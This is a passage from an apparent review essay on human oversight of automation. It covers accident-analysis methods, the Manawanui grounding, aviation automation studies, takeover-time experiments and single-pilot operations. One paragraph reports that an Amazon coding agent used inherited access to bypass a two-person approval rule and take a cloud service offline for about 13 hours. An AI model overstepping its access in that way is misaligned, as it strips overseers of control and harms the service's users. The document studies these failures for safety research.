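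On the Manawanui, the officer had twice remembered to leave autopilot before a turn. Before the third turn, the crew had begun darkening the ship for the night and the supervisor was talking about drills. An analyst using FRAM would ask what normally reminded the officer to change mode, and whether these routine activities interfered. This is a good question because a crew that depends on memory will succeed most of the time and may never notice the risk. But an analyst can find ordinary variations in the events before any accident, and FRAM gives little help in deciding which mattered.

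### Whether "human error" is a finding

Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, treat human error as the starting point of an analysis and want investigators to establish what the operators understood before examining the design. Kroll and colleagues likewise advise investigators to assume that operators acted in good faith on the information they had. The practical argument for this is that removing or retraining one officer leaves the same controls in place for the next.

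Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation and society, argues that human operators can be unfairly blamed for the failures of systems over which they had limited control. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and the system's reputation survives, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The aftermath in Tempe partly fits this description. Prosecutors charged the test car's operator but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. But she could have watched the road, so she had more control than the term suggests.

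People who defend individual accountability can reply that proficiency is a defence against accidents, and that an organisation that excuses every lapse will lose it. Designers cannot foresee every fault. When they miss one, everyone on board depends on an operator who knows the equipment and carries out the emergency drill. The drill would have worked on the Manawanui. European aviation law is compatible with this view. Its definition of a "just culture", quoted by Johnsen and Park, protects people from punishment for actions in keeping with their training and experience but does not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. The Manawanui Court could not make findings of guilt, but it recommended that the navy consider investigating possible offences.

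Johnsen and Park point out that the familiar claim that human error causes 80% of shipping accidents has no scientific basis. They cite estimates that poor design causes 40 to 50% of accidents, but they also describe taking 80% as a starting assumption, which is no better supported than the figure they reject. They concede that investigations vary too much in quality to give a good estimate. They are also reluctant to blame operators who had less than 3 to 10 minutes to understand a new situation. The Manawanui's officer had about three minutes. The range is a rule of thumb, based partly on a guideline for control room alarms, but it is a useful reason not to expect an instant diagnosis.

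The critics of "human error" have the better case on prevention. The phrase describes what happened on the Manawanui's bridge, but the navy can't learn from it what to change. Accountability still matters, though it should extend beyond the bridge to whoever endorsed an officer without the required courses and whoever sent the ship to do work that nobody had approved. Investigators also have a practical reason to keep discipline separate from the investigation. The Court gave 11 people formal rights to respond because its findings might harm their reputations. A witness who expects punishment has reason to say less about what they were thinking, and CAST depends on that information.

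### Analysing failures before deployment

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies Leveson's model to a system before an accident happens. The *STPA Handbook* explains that the method covers both broken components and unsafe interactions between components that all work.

1. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. The analyst draws the control structure.
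3. For each control action, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to omit it, to take it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop or continue it at the wrong time.
4. The analyst looks for reasons why a controller might do any of these things, including false beliefs.

On a ship like the Manawanui, one control action is switching from autopilot to manual control. Failing to switch before a turn near land is unsafe, and an officer might fail to switch because they believe they already have. An analyst would then have to ask how the officer could tell whether the autopilot was still on. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* applies the method in this way to the Boeing 777's autopilot, to find feedback that could mislead pilots about the mode.

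Human reliability analysis is a way to estimate how likely people are to make particular mistakes. It developed in the nuclear industry, and Jafarli and Al-Douri used a recent version called Phoenix to analyse Ethiopian 302. They took five tasks from the procedure for a runaway stabiliser: holding the control column, disengaging the autopilot, disengaging the autothrottle, cutting power to the trim motor and trimming by hand. For each task they listed the ways the crew could fail. They then used a Bayesian network, a diagram of how some conditions change the probability of others, to adjust a standard error rate. For example, high stress and poor attention raised the probability of operating the control column incorrectly from 0.00029 to 0.0008.

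Of the 13 crew failures that Jafarli and Al-Douri counted, nine were in acting, three in deciding and only one in gathering information. This is odd, because the captain's instruments were wrong and a false stall warning never stopped. The method probably contributed, because it starts from the correct checklist and so assumes the diagnosis that the crew had to make. The highest error probability was for trimming by hand, which the crew could not physically do at that speed. Jafarli and Al-Douri acknowledge that the method still needs failure modes for the automated system.

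*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, December 2025) describes a method that focuses on the exchanges between human and machine. The method represents each as going through its own cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The analyst draws the two cycles side by side and marks every point where information passes between them. At each point, the analyst adapts a general list of failures to the system and traces the causes and effects of each failure through the diagram.

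Some questions on the list concern the machine's output, such as whether a small change in the input produces a large change in the answer, and whether performance declines gradually near the edge of the operational envelope. Others concern whether the human uses the output as its designer intended, misuses it or ignores it.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary system that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings. They based the scenario on an incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft with a fuel emergency. If the controller cannot understand the system's recommendation in the time available, they may follow it blindly or learn to ignore the system even when it is right. Tracing the failure backwards suggests two possible causes. The data may come from the edge of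 the operational envelope, or the recommended order may keep changing with small changes in the traffic. The remedies include a warning near the edge of the envelope and a check on how often controllers accept the advice.

This is a sensible way to find problems while a design is still easy to change, including advice that is technically correct but arrives in an unusable form. But Larwood and colleagues give no fixed procedure for the tracing step, and an invented example cannot show whether the method predicts the failures that later occur.

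### Agreement between analysts, and hindsight

If two analysts code the same accident differently, a count of causes across many accidents may reflect the analysts more than the accidents. HFACS is the method most exposed to this problem because people use it for such counts. Wiegmann and Shappell (2001), for example, used it to count the causes of airline accidents in *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested the Australian Defence Force's version on air traffic control incidents and found it unreliable. Different coders often chose different categories, and the same coder did not always make the same choice twice. In the Manawanui accident, one analyst might code the failure to follow the emergency card as a poor decision, another as a memory lapse and a third as a violation.

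CAST and FRAM leave even more to judgement, since the analyst decides which controllers or functions to include. The terms of an inquiry also affect what it finds. The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Court of Inquiry Identifies Training in Loss of Survey Vessel* (2025) reports that the interim findings on the Manawanui blamed the crew. At that stage the Court had heard 28 witnesses, mainly about the grounding. It left most of the questions about the organisation for a second phase, and had heard 64 witnesses by the end. The interim report alone gives a different idea of the cause than the full inquiry does.

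Hindsight affects all of these methods. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out judged that outcome more predictable than those who did not know it did. An investigator of the Manawanui, working at a desk, can easily reason that two thrusters rarely fail together, so the officer should have suspected something the thrusters had in common, such as the autopilot. That would have been much harder for the officer to work out on the ship.

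The bias remains when investigators blame the organisation instead of the operator. *Sources of Failure*, a chapter on incident reporting, observes that many investigators infer a bad safety culture from the accident itself. It gives the example of the Aurora Australis, an Australian research ship that caught fire when a fuel line split and diesel reached hot machinery. The ship's operators had fitted flexible fuel hoses without proper approval, which looks careless, but they had also tried repeatedly to solve a known problem with the fuel pipes.

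CAST gives some protection against hindsight because the analyst must explain why each belief made sense, but the analyst still chooses those explanations knowing the outcome. The Manawanui's earlier thruster defect seems relevant because the officer wrongly suspected the thrusters. If he had thought of the autopilot at once, nobody would have mentioned the defect. STPA avoids this problem because there is no outcome to know, but the analyst must then judge which of many possible failures deserve attention. Analysts could better check any of these explanations against voyages that ended safely, for example by finding out how often other officers tried to turn a ship in autopilot and what made them notice.

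## What incident reports, operating data and interviews show

Accident investigators know far more about the few crews who failed to catch a mistake than about the many who caught one. Airlines and researchers have tried to fill this gap by putting observers on ordinary flights, collecting pilots' accounts of their own errors, and interviewing people who work with automation. Shipping and road transport have less of this material.

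### The missing denominator

Imagine two fleets whose ships use different navigation software. The figures are invented.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Voyages | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Software errors | 1,000 | 20 |
| Errors the crew caught | 990 | 10 |
| Errors that ended in an accident | 10 | 10 |

Fleets A and B each have ten accident reports, and each report describes a software error that the crew missed. Fleet A's crews catch 99% of the errors and Fleet B's catch only half, but the accident reports alone don't show this difference. Fleet A's owner should fix the software, while Fleet B's owner should find out what makes the errors hard to see. Without crews, if every error ended in an accident, Fleet A would go from 10 accidents to 1,000, and Fleet B from 10 to 20.

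The accident reports don't give the number of errors that crews had a chance to catch, so they can't be used to calculate what share crews caught. They also leave out cases where a crew overrode software that was working properly and came to no harm, so they can't show how common perceived failures are.

This gap affects decisions about crewing. Some people have argued for a much smaller role for pilots by citing the figure that attributes up to 80% of aviation accidents to human error. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA paper, objects that without data on how people make flights go well, such decisions rest on a small and unrepresentative sample. In Fleet A, removing the humans would be disastrous even though human error would figure in every accident.

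### Accidents compared with ordinary flights

Two US aviation safety committees set up a group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers to update a 1996 study of how pilots work with automation. Its results are in the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). (CAST here stands for the Commercial Aviation Safety Team and has nothing to do with the method of causal analysis.) The group used:

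- reports on 26 accidents and 20 major incidents
- 734 reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a confidential US scheme for pilots, controllers and others, from 2001 to 2007
- combined data from 9,155 normal flights, which trained observers had watched from the cockpit, and more than 2,200 of the observers' written accounts
- interviews with eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation.

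Equipment malfunctions played a part in 15% of the accidents and more than half of the major incidents. They also occurred on 20% of the normal flights observed, where crews usually dealt with them routinely. Most of these malfunctions were presumably minor, and many probably had nothing to do with automation. Still, crews cope with faulty equipment every day, and accident files contain only the rare cases that went badly.

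Errors in manual flying were a factor in more than 60% of the accidents. Some pilots made the wrong control inputs, and others failed to take over after the autopilot disconnected, sometimes because they had not noticed. Nearly everyone the group interviewed worried that pilots were losing their manual skills, but few had direct evidence, because airlines do not usually collect data on those skills. The group did cite a 1995 study that found differences in manual control between pilots of more and less automated aircraft, particularly in abnormal situations. The concern is plausible, but the interviews are mainly evidence that it is common.

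Pilots selected the wrong mode in about seven of the 26 accidents (27%). Observers said the way pilots used modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor or marginal ratings for use of automation during take-off and climb, and to more than 40% of those during descent and landing. These percentages cover only crews whom the observers had rated badly, so they do not show how many flights overall had a mode problem.

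The observers' accounts also suggest that preparation helps protect a crew from confusion. The crews who avoided it had worked out beforehand what the aircraft would do in each mode, and had discussed this in more detail than the procedures required. Many airlines had told pilots to read out each mode change and check it with each other, but crews who did so correctly still got confused at times. Several airlines told the group that they had emphasized calling out modes so much that pilots risked neglecting the flight path.

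Some of this knowledge comes only with time on the aircraft. In a 2011 Boeing survey that the group cites, 61% of pilots said they had repeatedly had difficulty with the flight management system, the computer that holds the planned route, during their first six months on a new type. Only 25% said their training had prepared them adequately. These difficulties would appear in an accident file only if they led to an accident.

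Ordinary flights also show how a risky habit can survive. An approach is unstabilised when the aircraft has not settled at the right speed, height or configuration for landing. Crews are generally supposed to abandon such an approach and go around for another attempt, but only 3% did. Another 87% landed safely within every limit, and the remaining 10% landed safely but exceeded a limit, for example by touching down slightly long. Of the crews who went around, 98% exceeded some limit. A pilot learning from experience alone could reasonably conclude that it was better to continue, although a rare accident might prove that wrong.

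Most of the group's 18 recommendations concern training, procedures and equipment, but in one it asks investigators to combine data from different kinds of sources and to look for underlying causes such as company policy. The group also found that very few sources record what pilots do well. It warned that its percentages apply only to the events it reviewed, so they are not estimates of how often these problems occur in flight.

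A panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, also studied automation, and one of its 17 findings was that dependence on automation is under-reported. A reporting scheme cannot easily correct this, because a pilot whose skills are fading may have no event to report until those skills are needed. According to *Participation in ICAO PERSONNEL TRAINING AND LICENSING PANEL (PTLP)* (Straume, 2026), ICAO's training and licensing panel is still reviewing automation dependency and possible remedies.

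### What pilots put right

The FAA sponsored a study of successes because data on them were lacking. For *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (2023), Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj reviewed 92 publications and then analysed 14 accidents in which the crew had prevented a worse outcome. Sarter had been a member of the earlier working group, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

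Much of what pilots contribute is routine. The working group found that only one flight in ten finishes as the crew first entered it in the computer. Sarter and colleagues cite research showing that, on a common type of arrival route, only 12% of flights follow the prescribed path and altitudes exactly. More than 40% of the deviations from these routes reported to ASRS were intentional, often to deal with traffic, a change of runway or trouble with the automation. A program that simply counted deviations would score many of these corrections as errors.

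In some of the emergencies, pilots clearly overruled a machine. On Qantas 32 in 2010, an engine burst and damaged the left wing, and the monitoring system produced nearly 60 messages. The crew ignored one of its procedures, which called for correcting an imbalance by moving fuel from the undamaged wing to the leaking, damaged one. Even with five pilots in the cockpit, they took 50 minutes to work through the relevant procedures. On Qantas 72, whose computers twice pitched the nose down, the captain worked out that his display was unreliable and flew using the first officer's.

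Sarter and colleagues also compared five flights that lost power from both engines. On TransAsia 235 in 2015, a fault made an automatic system feather one engine's propeller, turning its blades so that it produced no thrust. The crew misdiagnosed the problem and shut down the working engine, and 43 of the 58 people on board died. Air Transat 236 ran out of fuel over the Atlantic in 2001, and its pilots glided to a landing that everyone survived. The comparison suggests that calm crews who communicated well did better.

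That may be true, but five accidents are too few to show it. The TransAsia crew were at about 1,500 feet, while the Air Transat crew lost their first engine at 39,000 feet and had far longer to think. Knowing that everybody survived also makes it easier to describe a crew as calm. The study's summary lists a military background as a contributor to safe outcomes, although the main text says that establishing this would require analysing more accidents.

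Accidents chosen because the crew did well cannot show how often crews catch errors. Ten reports of brilliant rescues in the invented fleets would be no more informative about that rate than ten reports of failures. The 14 accidents do show that crews can solve problems for which no procedure exists, and anyone who wants to replace a pilot with software should have to explain what the software would do in those cases. In ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), a NASA team goes further, writing that airline pilots spend the vast majority of their time on actions that make flights safer. ALPA is a pilots' union and has an interest in that conclusion. Observers on ordinary flights could test it by recording how often pilots correct the automation and how often they disrupt it.

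### Groundings and interviews at sea

Shipping has no comparable collection of observed voyages, so researchers depend heavily on accident reports. In *Human Machine Interaction Failure Modes in Maritime Grounding Accidents*, Kaci and Sharma (2026) divided 30 groundings since 2012, drawn mainly from MAIB reports, into 569 decision points, which were moments when somebody's action or failure to act changed the ship's margin of safety. They coded each one for features such as fatigue, an ignored alarm or a delayed decision, then analysed statistically which features tended to occur together.

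Two patterns accounted for about 63% of the variation in the first analysis. In "passive navigation", an officer alone on watch relies on the automation, doesn't use other information and fails to make a decision. In "overloaded navigation", a busy team communicates badly and corrects the ship's course too late, and junior officers may hesitate to challenge a senior one. Kaci and Sharma suggest that software could monitor for both patterns. For example, it could prompt an officer who has left the ship on automatic track control for a long time without checking the chart.

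The patterns are believable, and the evening the Royal Majesty grounded resembles the first pattern. However, Kaci and Sharma overstate their findings when they write that their analysis has proven that groundings are not random. Some of the features almost have to occur together, since an officer alone on watch has nobody to cross-check the work. The 569 decision points also come from only 30 accidents, about 19 from each, so they are not independent of one another.

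The study also includes no safe voyages for comparison. Officers often stand quiet watches with the automation on and reach port without trouble. If passive navigation is common on those voyages, software that detects it will produce many unnecessary prompts, and officers will learn to dismiss them. The Manawanui case does not fit either pattern neatly, because several people were on the bridge and reacted within seconds, but they were responding to a failure that had not happened.

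Interviews can reveal needs that accident reports miss. Researchers on ECAMARIS, the three-year project behind the "digital crew member" that ABB describes, asked seafarers how they divided tasks on the bridge and how they worked with each other and with the equipment. The seafarers' answers led the project to add health reports and limit alerts to its concept.

These additions target silent failures and use outside the envelope. They may not help an officer who has mistaken the mode or does not know which console controls the steering. ABB does not say how many seafarers were interviewed or describe any trial of the revised concept, so the interviews provide good ideas but do not show that those ideas work.

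Near misses could supply part of the missing denominator, but mariners often don't report them. The usual reporting route adds to the fear of punishment that a master mariner described to Gardner. International safety rules require shipping companies to have a procedure for reporting hazardous events, so a report normally goes to the company that decides whether to employ the mariner again. Because a near miss leaves no damage to explain, an officer who doesn't report it will probably never be found out. Reporting it means taking a personal risk for the benefit of other crews.

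### Who reports, and what is missing

| System | Who reports | What it records | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Pilots, controllers and others, voluntarily | The reporter's own account of an event | Events that nobody noticed or chose to report; the number of uneventful flights |
| US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles | Manufacturers and operators, by law | Certain crashes in which the automation was on shortly before impact | Near misses; distance driven; crashes the company never hears about |
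| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems, by law | Deaths and other serious incidents | Near misses; most aircraft, road vehicles and marine equipment |
| Public AI incident databases | Editors, working from media reports | A summary of the event with links | Events the press did not cover; often, what the user could see or stop |

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) reduces the risk of reporting a problem. NASA runs it separately from the regulator, the FAA, and removes names from the reports. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. Because the reporter was there, an ASRS report can explain what a pilot intended and why, which recorders cannot. But reporters write from memory and are usually not trained observers, and they cannot report a failure that the crew never detected.

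Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes on US roads if the driving automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The requirement covers both driverless cars and systems that a driver supervises. The number of reports is hard to compare between companies, because a manufacturer whose cars transmit data after a crash will learn of more crashes, and so report more, than one that has to wait to hear from somebody else. Ford had to wait in this way after both BlueCruise crashes.

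The order also depends on data that the car may not have kept. In its 2026 report on the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB found that no US rule requires partial-automation systems to record crash data. Airliners must carry flight recorders, and many ships must carry voyage data recorders. A car company can therefore be legally required to report that its automation was on, but not to build a car that stores the evidence. This gap seems the easiest to close, because the car's computers already have the information while it is driving.

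The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents will not apply directly to most digital crew members, because the Act leaves aircraft, road vehicles and marine equipment largely to their own safety laws. Where the duty does apply, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the national authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it and within 10 if someone has died. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

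Public databases cover a wider range of AI, including agents that write code or operate a computer on someone's behalf. For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched two of these databases. From 3,754 records, they kept 695 incidents in which the failure arose in the interaction between an agent and the people using or encountering it. They sorted these into 12 kinds of failure, such as an agent going beyond what the user thought they had delegated, or giving the user no chance to intervene in time.

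All 12 kinds occurred both when the user took part in each step and when the agent worked largely alone. Requiring a person's approval therefore doesn't guarantee safety. In 2025, an Amazon coding agent inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues argue that what a person can see, stop or undo depends on how an organisation sets up the agent as well as on the underlying model. A similar issue arose with the John S. McCain's backup steering mode.

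Wang and colleagues also estimated how many incidents their search had missed. They checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests it missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of those that qualified. None of the 23 needed a new category, which is some reassurance about the list of failures, but the databases hold only what the press noticed. Their entries also rarely record consistently whether the user had to approve each action, whether the agent was running in the background, or what it had access to. The researchers could therefore classify autonomy only as low or high, which is too coarse to show how much supervision would have prevented a given failure.

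## Experiments on one person taking over from failed automation

Researchers choose when the automation fails in an experiment, so they know exactly how many failures people had a chance to catch, unlike in most incident records. But many participants are students, and they know a failure may be coming.

### Why people stop watching steady automation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation complacency harms performance. Forty people each spent four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulation. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The share of malfunctions that the routine detected stayed either low or high for some people and switched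 between low and high every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, the people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching what it missed. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was, so the failures were not hard to see. People with other work to do had apparently stopped looking, much as the Ford driver in San Antonio kept returning to his charging directions. Because the sessions were short, the result does not contradict Bainbridge's warning that attention fades on a long, quiet watch.

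### Does more automation make failures worse?

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them co-wrote. It found that as the degree of automation (DOA) rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but operators had worse situation awareness and performed worse after the automation failed. They call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

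Few of the original experiments reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance. It then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for work after a failure. Performance after a failure declined with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it.

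The decline was steepest, at −0.90, when automation that only analysed information was compared with automation that also chose what to do. Only two of the nine experiments made that comparison, and the same three researchers ran both, so the result is limited evidence that the operator should keep making the decisions.

The meta-analysis also included very few experienced operators. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore looked for the trade-off among expert operators in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. Software guided the crews through test procedures on a pressure relief system, with three degrees of automation and a manual version for comparison. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled it no worse than the others, and they scored better on the study's measure of situation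 awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the crews never had to take over from failed automation, because the valve had failed and not the software. They also objected that the awareness test covered which readings were important but not their current values, and that eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal a difference. The operators had reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

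The objection about the valve is strong. Software that works can help a crew with a fault elsewhere in the plant, but that is a different, though useful, finding. Still, the reply doesn't supply the missing evidence from experts, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real workplaces.

### Six missed conflicts in simulated air traffic control

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested the trade-off with 204 students. Each student controlled a sector that usually held about eight aircraft. Two aircraft were in conflict if they were going to come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. Over three half-hour scenarios, each student met 30 conflicts and 18 near misses, in which the aircraft would pass close together but stay outside these limits.

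Half the students used a lower degree of automation, which highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. The student had to judge whether the pair would conflict and, if so, move one of them. The other half used a higher degree of automation, which resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both systems failed without warning on the same six conflicts. The lower degree of automation did not highlight them and the higher degree did not resolve them, so the student had to handle them manually.

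Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the automation missed. An aircraft flying at 510 knots, a speed shown in the simulation, covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the minimum separation. The share of failures that students caught did not differ significantly between the groups, though it may still have differed. The response times include only the conflicts that students resolved.

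The students with less automation more often tried to separate aircraft that were not in conflict, and they trusted their system less. Their workload was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The higher degree of automation therefore clearly slowed students after failures, without clearly reducing their workload.

Griffiths and colleagues paused the simulation every three minutes and asked the students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10, to see whether the ratings could predict a poor response before the automation failed. When a student's workload was one point above their own average, their odds of catching the next failure were lower by a factor of 1.75. A student who normally caught 80% of failures would then catch about 70%. With one extra point of fatigue, the odds were lower by a factor of 1.40. A system could in principle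 use such ratings to adjust how much of the task it does, but controllers are unlikely to want to answer a questionnaire every three minutes.

### Counting all the missed conflicts

An employer choosing between the two systems would want to know how many conflicts get through in total. The experiment can't be used to work this out, because Griffiths and colleagues did not measure how well students handled the conflicts that the automation dealt with correctly. Those conflicts could affect the total because a student with less automation has to resolve all 30 conflicts and can miss a highlighted one, while a student with more automation only has to catch the six failures.

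Let *r* be the automation's reliability, the share of conflicts it handles correctly. Let *h* be the share of highlighted conflicts that the operator misses. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of automation failures that the operator misses with the lower and higher degree of automation respectively. The share of all conflicts that get through is then:

- lower degree: *r* × *h* + (1 − *r*) × *a*
- higher degree: (1 − *r*) × *b*

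The table uses invented miss rates of 2% for *h*, 20% for *a* and 30% for *b*. It assumes that these rates stay the same at every level of reliability, that the higher system never creates a new conflict, and that all misses are equally serious.

| Reliability | Missed per 1,000 conflicts, lower degree | Missed per 1,000 conflicts, higher degree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 110 | 150 |
| 80% | 56 | 60 |
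| 90% | 38 | 30 |
| 99% | 22 | 3 |

With these rates, the two systems perform equally well at a reliability of about 83%. Below that, keeping the operator involved is better. Above it, the operator's occasional misses of highlighted conflicts outnumber the extra failures that get past a less involved operator. If *a* and *b* are equal, which the experiment does not rule out, the higher degree of automation does better at every level of reliability.

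The assumption of constant miss rates is doubtful, since people probably catch a smaller share of failures as failures become rarer. At 99% reliability this would not change the result, because an operator who missed all ten failures would still let through fewer conflicts than the 22 under the lower degree of automation.

The trade-off is therefore a weak argument against highly reliable automation if the aim is only to reduce misses, but a stronger one if delay is harmful or the automation tends to fail in the cases that people also find hardest.

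### Two results on trust

The same laboratory had previously tested 102 students on the higher-automation version of this task. *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2024) reported that each one-point rise in a student's trust was associated with a 9.8-second slower response to the next failure. The slowing was greatest in students who already trusted the automation more than most. This is what one would expect from complacency. In the 2025 experiment, a one-point rise in trust instead raised the odds of catching the next failure by a factor of 1.36.

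One result concerns speed and the other accuracy, so they do not directly contradict each other. In 2025 the benefit appeared when the researchers combined both groups, and also when they looked only at students with the lower degree of automation. Among students with the higher degree, who had the same system as the earlier students, trust predicted neither speed nor accuracy, so the earlier finding failed to replicate.

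Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the 2025 students' trust reflected how well they had learned to predict the automation. This is plausible for the highlighting system, because students could see which pairs it highlighted and judge whether it was right. Someone who knows what a system normally highlights is more likely to notice when a highlight is missing. Students have less to learn from when a system resolves conflicts without drawing attention to them.

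Practice could also explain the result. If students became both more trusting and more skilled during the session, trust would predict accuracy without causing it, and the statistical models did not include time on the task. The result could also be due to chance. The main analysis tested each of the four ratings in three ways against both speed and accuracy, so about one false positive among the 24 tests would be unsurprising. Chance is less likely to explain all four of the effects it found, but the trust effect is the least secure, given the earlier result.

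Neither experiment deliberately varied trust. A better test would do so, for example by giving people different accounts of the same system's reliability, and see whether their responses changed. Until someone does this, designers have no good reason to raise or lower trust for its own sake.

### How long drivers and pilots need

Drivers supervising automation respond much sooner to a failure when their hands are on the wheel. In *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better During a Level-2 Silent Failure?*, Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) studied drivers whose automation failed without warning. Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, and those with their hands off after 8.5 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels almost 500 feet in the extra 4.8 seconds. Every hands-on driver acted before the car drifted across the lane boundary.

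This is evidence against hands-free systems such as Ford's BlueCruise, but it applies mainly to steering failures. Drivers holding the wheel may feel the car begin to wander, but they have to be looking at the road to notice a stationary car ahead. The drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia might not have looked up in time even if they had been holding the wheel.

Some systems do warn the driver. Bazilinskyy (2026) expects regular requests to take over, because poor weather, roadworks, tunnels and merging traffic can all fall outside the conditions a car is designed to handle. In the studies cited by *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a British government report, drivers took between 3 and 20 seconds to respond to such a request. At 70 mph, a car travels about 300 feet in 3 seconds and 2,000 feet in 20.

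Much of that range may depend on what the driver has to do. According to the British report, basic perception is quick and more complex activities take longer. A driver can grasp the wheel within a few seconds without knowing what is in the next lane, so a quick takeover is not necessarily safe. Allowing just enough time for the average driver would also give about half of drivers too little time.

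Takeovers at sea can also be slow because a person has to decide to ask for help. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, a survey of senior mariners about being called to the bridge, warns that junior officers may call the master too late for any decisive action. The Manawanui's captain reached the bridge only moments before impact. A laboratory task that starts timing at the moment of failure, with the operator already at the controls, leaves out this delay.

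Pilots may also have to overcome startle and surprise. Startle is an involuntary reaction to something sudden, such as a loud alarm, and it passes quickly. Surprise is the discovery that events do not match expectations, and it can last until the pilot understands what is happening. The crew of Air France 447 may have experienced both. Students who expect an automation failure every few minutes will feel little of either, so the experiments on degree of automation cannot measure the effects of startle and surprise.

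Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design*, describe a European project's idea for a software assistant that would direct a startled pilot's attention to the most relevant instruments. Their own prototype works through the engine shutdown checklist when an engine's oil overheats and the second pilot is incapacitated. It waits 5 to 10 seconds before each action so that the remaining pilot can check or stop it.

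Four professional pilots helped design the assistant and tried it in a simulator. They thought that switching off an engine was too serious a step for the software to take alone. Their caution is sensible, since even a human crew can shut down the wrong engine, as happened on TransAsia Flight 235. The pilots also disliked having the assistant narrate its actions aloud, mainly because this could mask other sounds and delay urgent tasks. A trial with four pilots can reveal faults in a prototype, but it is too small to show that the assistant makes flying safer.

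### Flying with one pilot at the controls

Manufacturers want to reduce the number of pilots in airliners, which would leave one pilot alone to take over when automation fails. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has examined two versions of this idea. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot is on board.

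*Single-pilot airline operations* (Harris, 2023) cites estimates that removing one pilot would cut the cost of a flight by only 2 to 4%. Another motive is a shortage of pilots. However, a single-pilot airliner would need help from the ground, and Harris points out that removing a pilot saves money only if each ground worker supports more than one aircraft.

*Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, summarises a series of simulator experiments in which NASA tested such ground support. In the first, ten crews handled diversions to other airports, both sitting together and working from separate stations. When apart, the pilots were less sure who was flying the aircraft, whether the other pilot was entering a new altitude, and whether an action was complete. Such doubts about control also preceded the John S. McCain collision. In a second experiment, with 18 crews, NASA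 added displays showing who was responsible for each task, and the pilots shared more of the information they needed for decisions.

In that experiment, a ground worker who began helping an aircraft in trouble stopped looking after the others. The researchers concluded that such an aircraft needs one person's full attention and that somebody else must take over the rest. Needing a second person reduces the savings. If a storm put many aircraft in difficulty at once, it could also lead to a backlog like the one Waymo had in San Francisco.

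A third experiment, with 35 airline pilots, was more encouraging. Some of the pilots on the ground had been following the troubled flight before they took it over, while others had only a brief message. The two groups performed equally well. This is surprising if, as Bainbridge argued, an operator needs time to understand the situation. The researchers credit the displays with helping the pilots understand it quickly. But these were diversions, which give the pilot some time to think, so the result may not hold for an aircraft that is about to stall.

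*Single pilot concept of operations* draws on 47 accidents and 237 incidents involving small jets that already fly with one pilot, along with interviews and a survey of 100 airline pilots. The main human hazards came from having nobody else to monitor the flight, share the work, maintain situation awareness and check decisions. These categories can help a designer replace the second pilot's contributions, but they do not measure the added risk of flying with one pilot.

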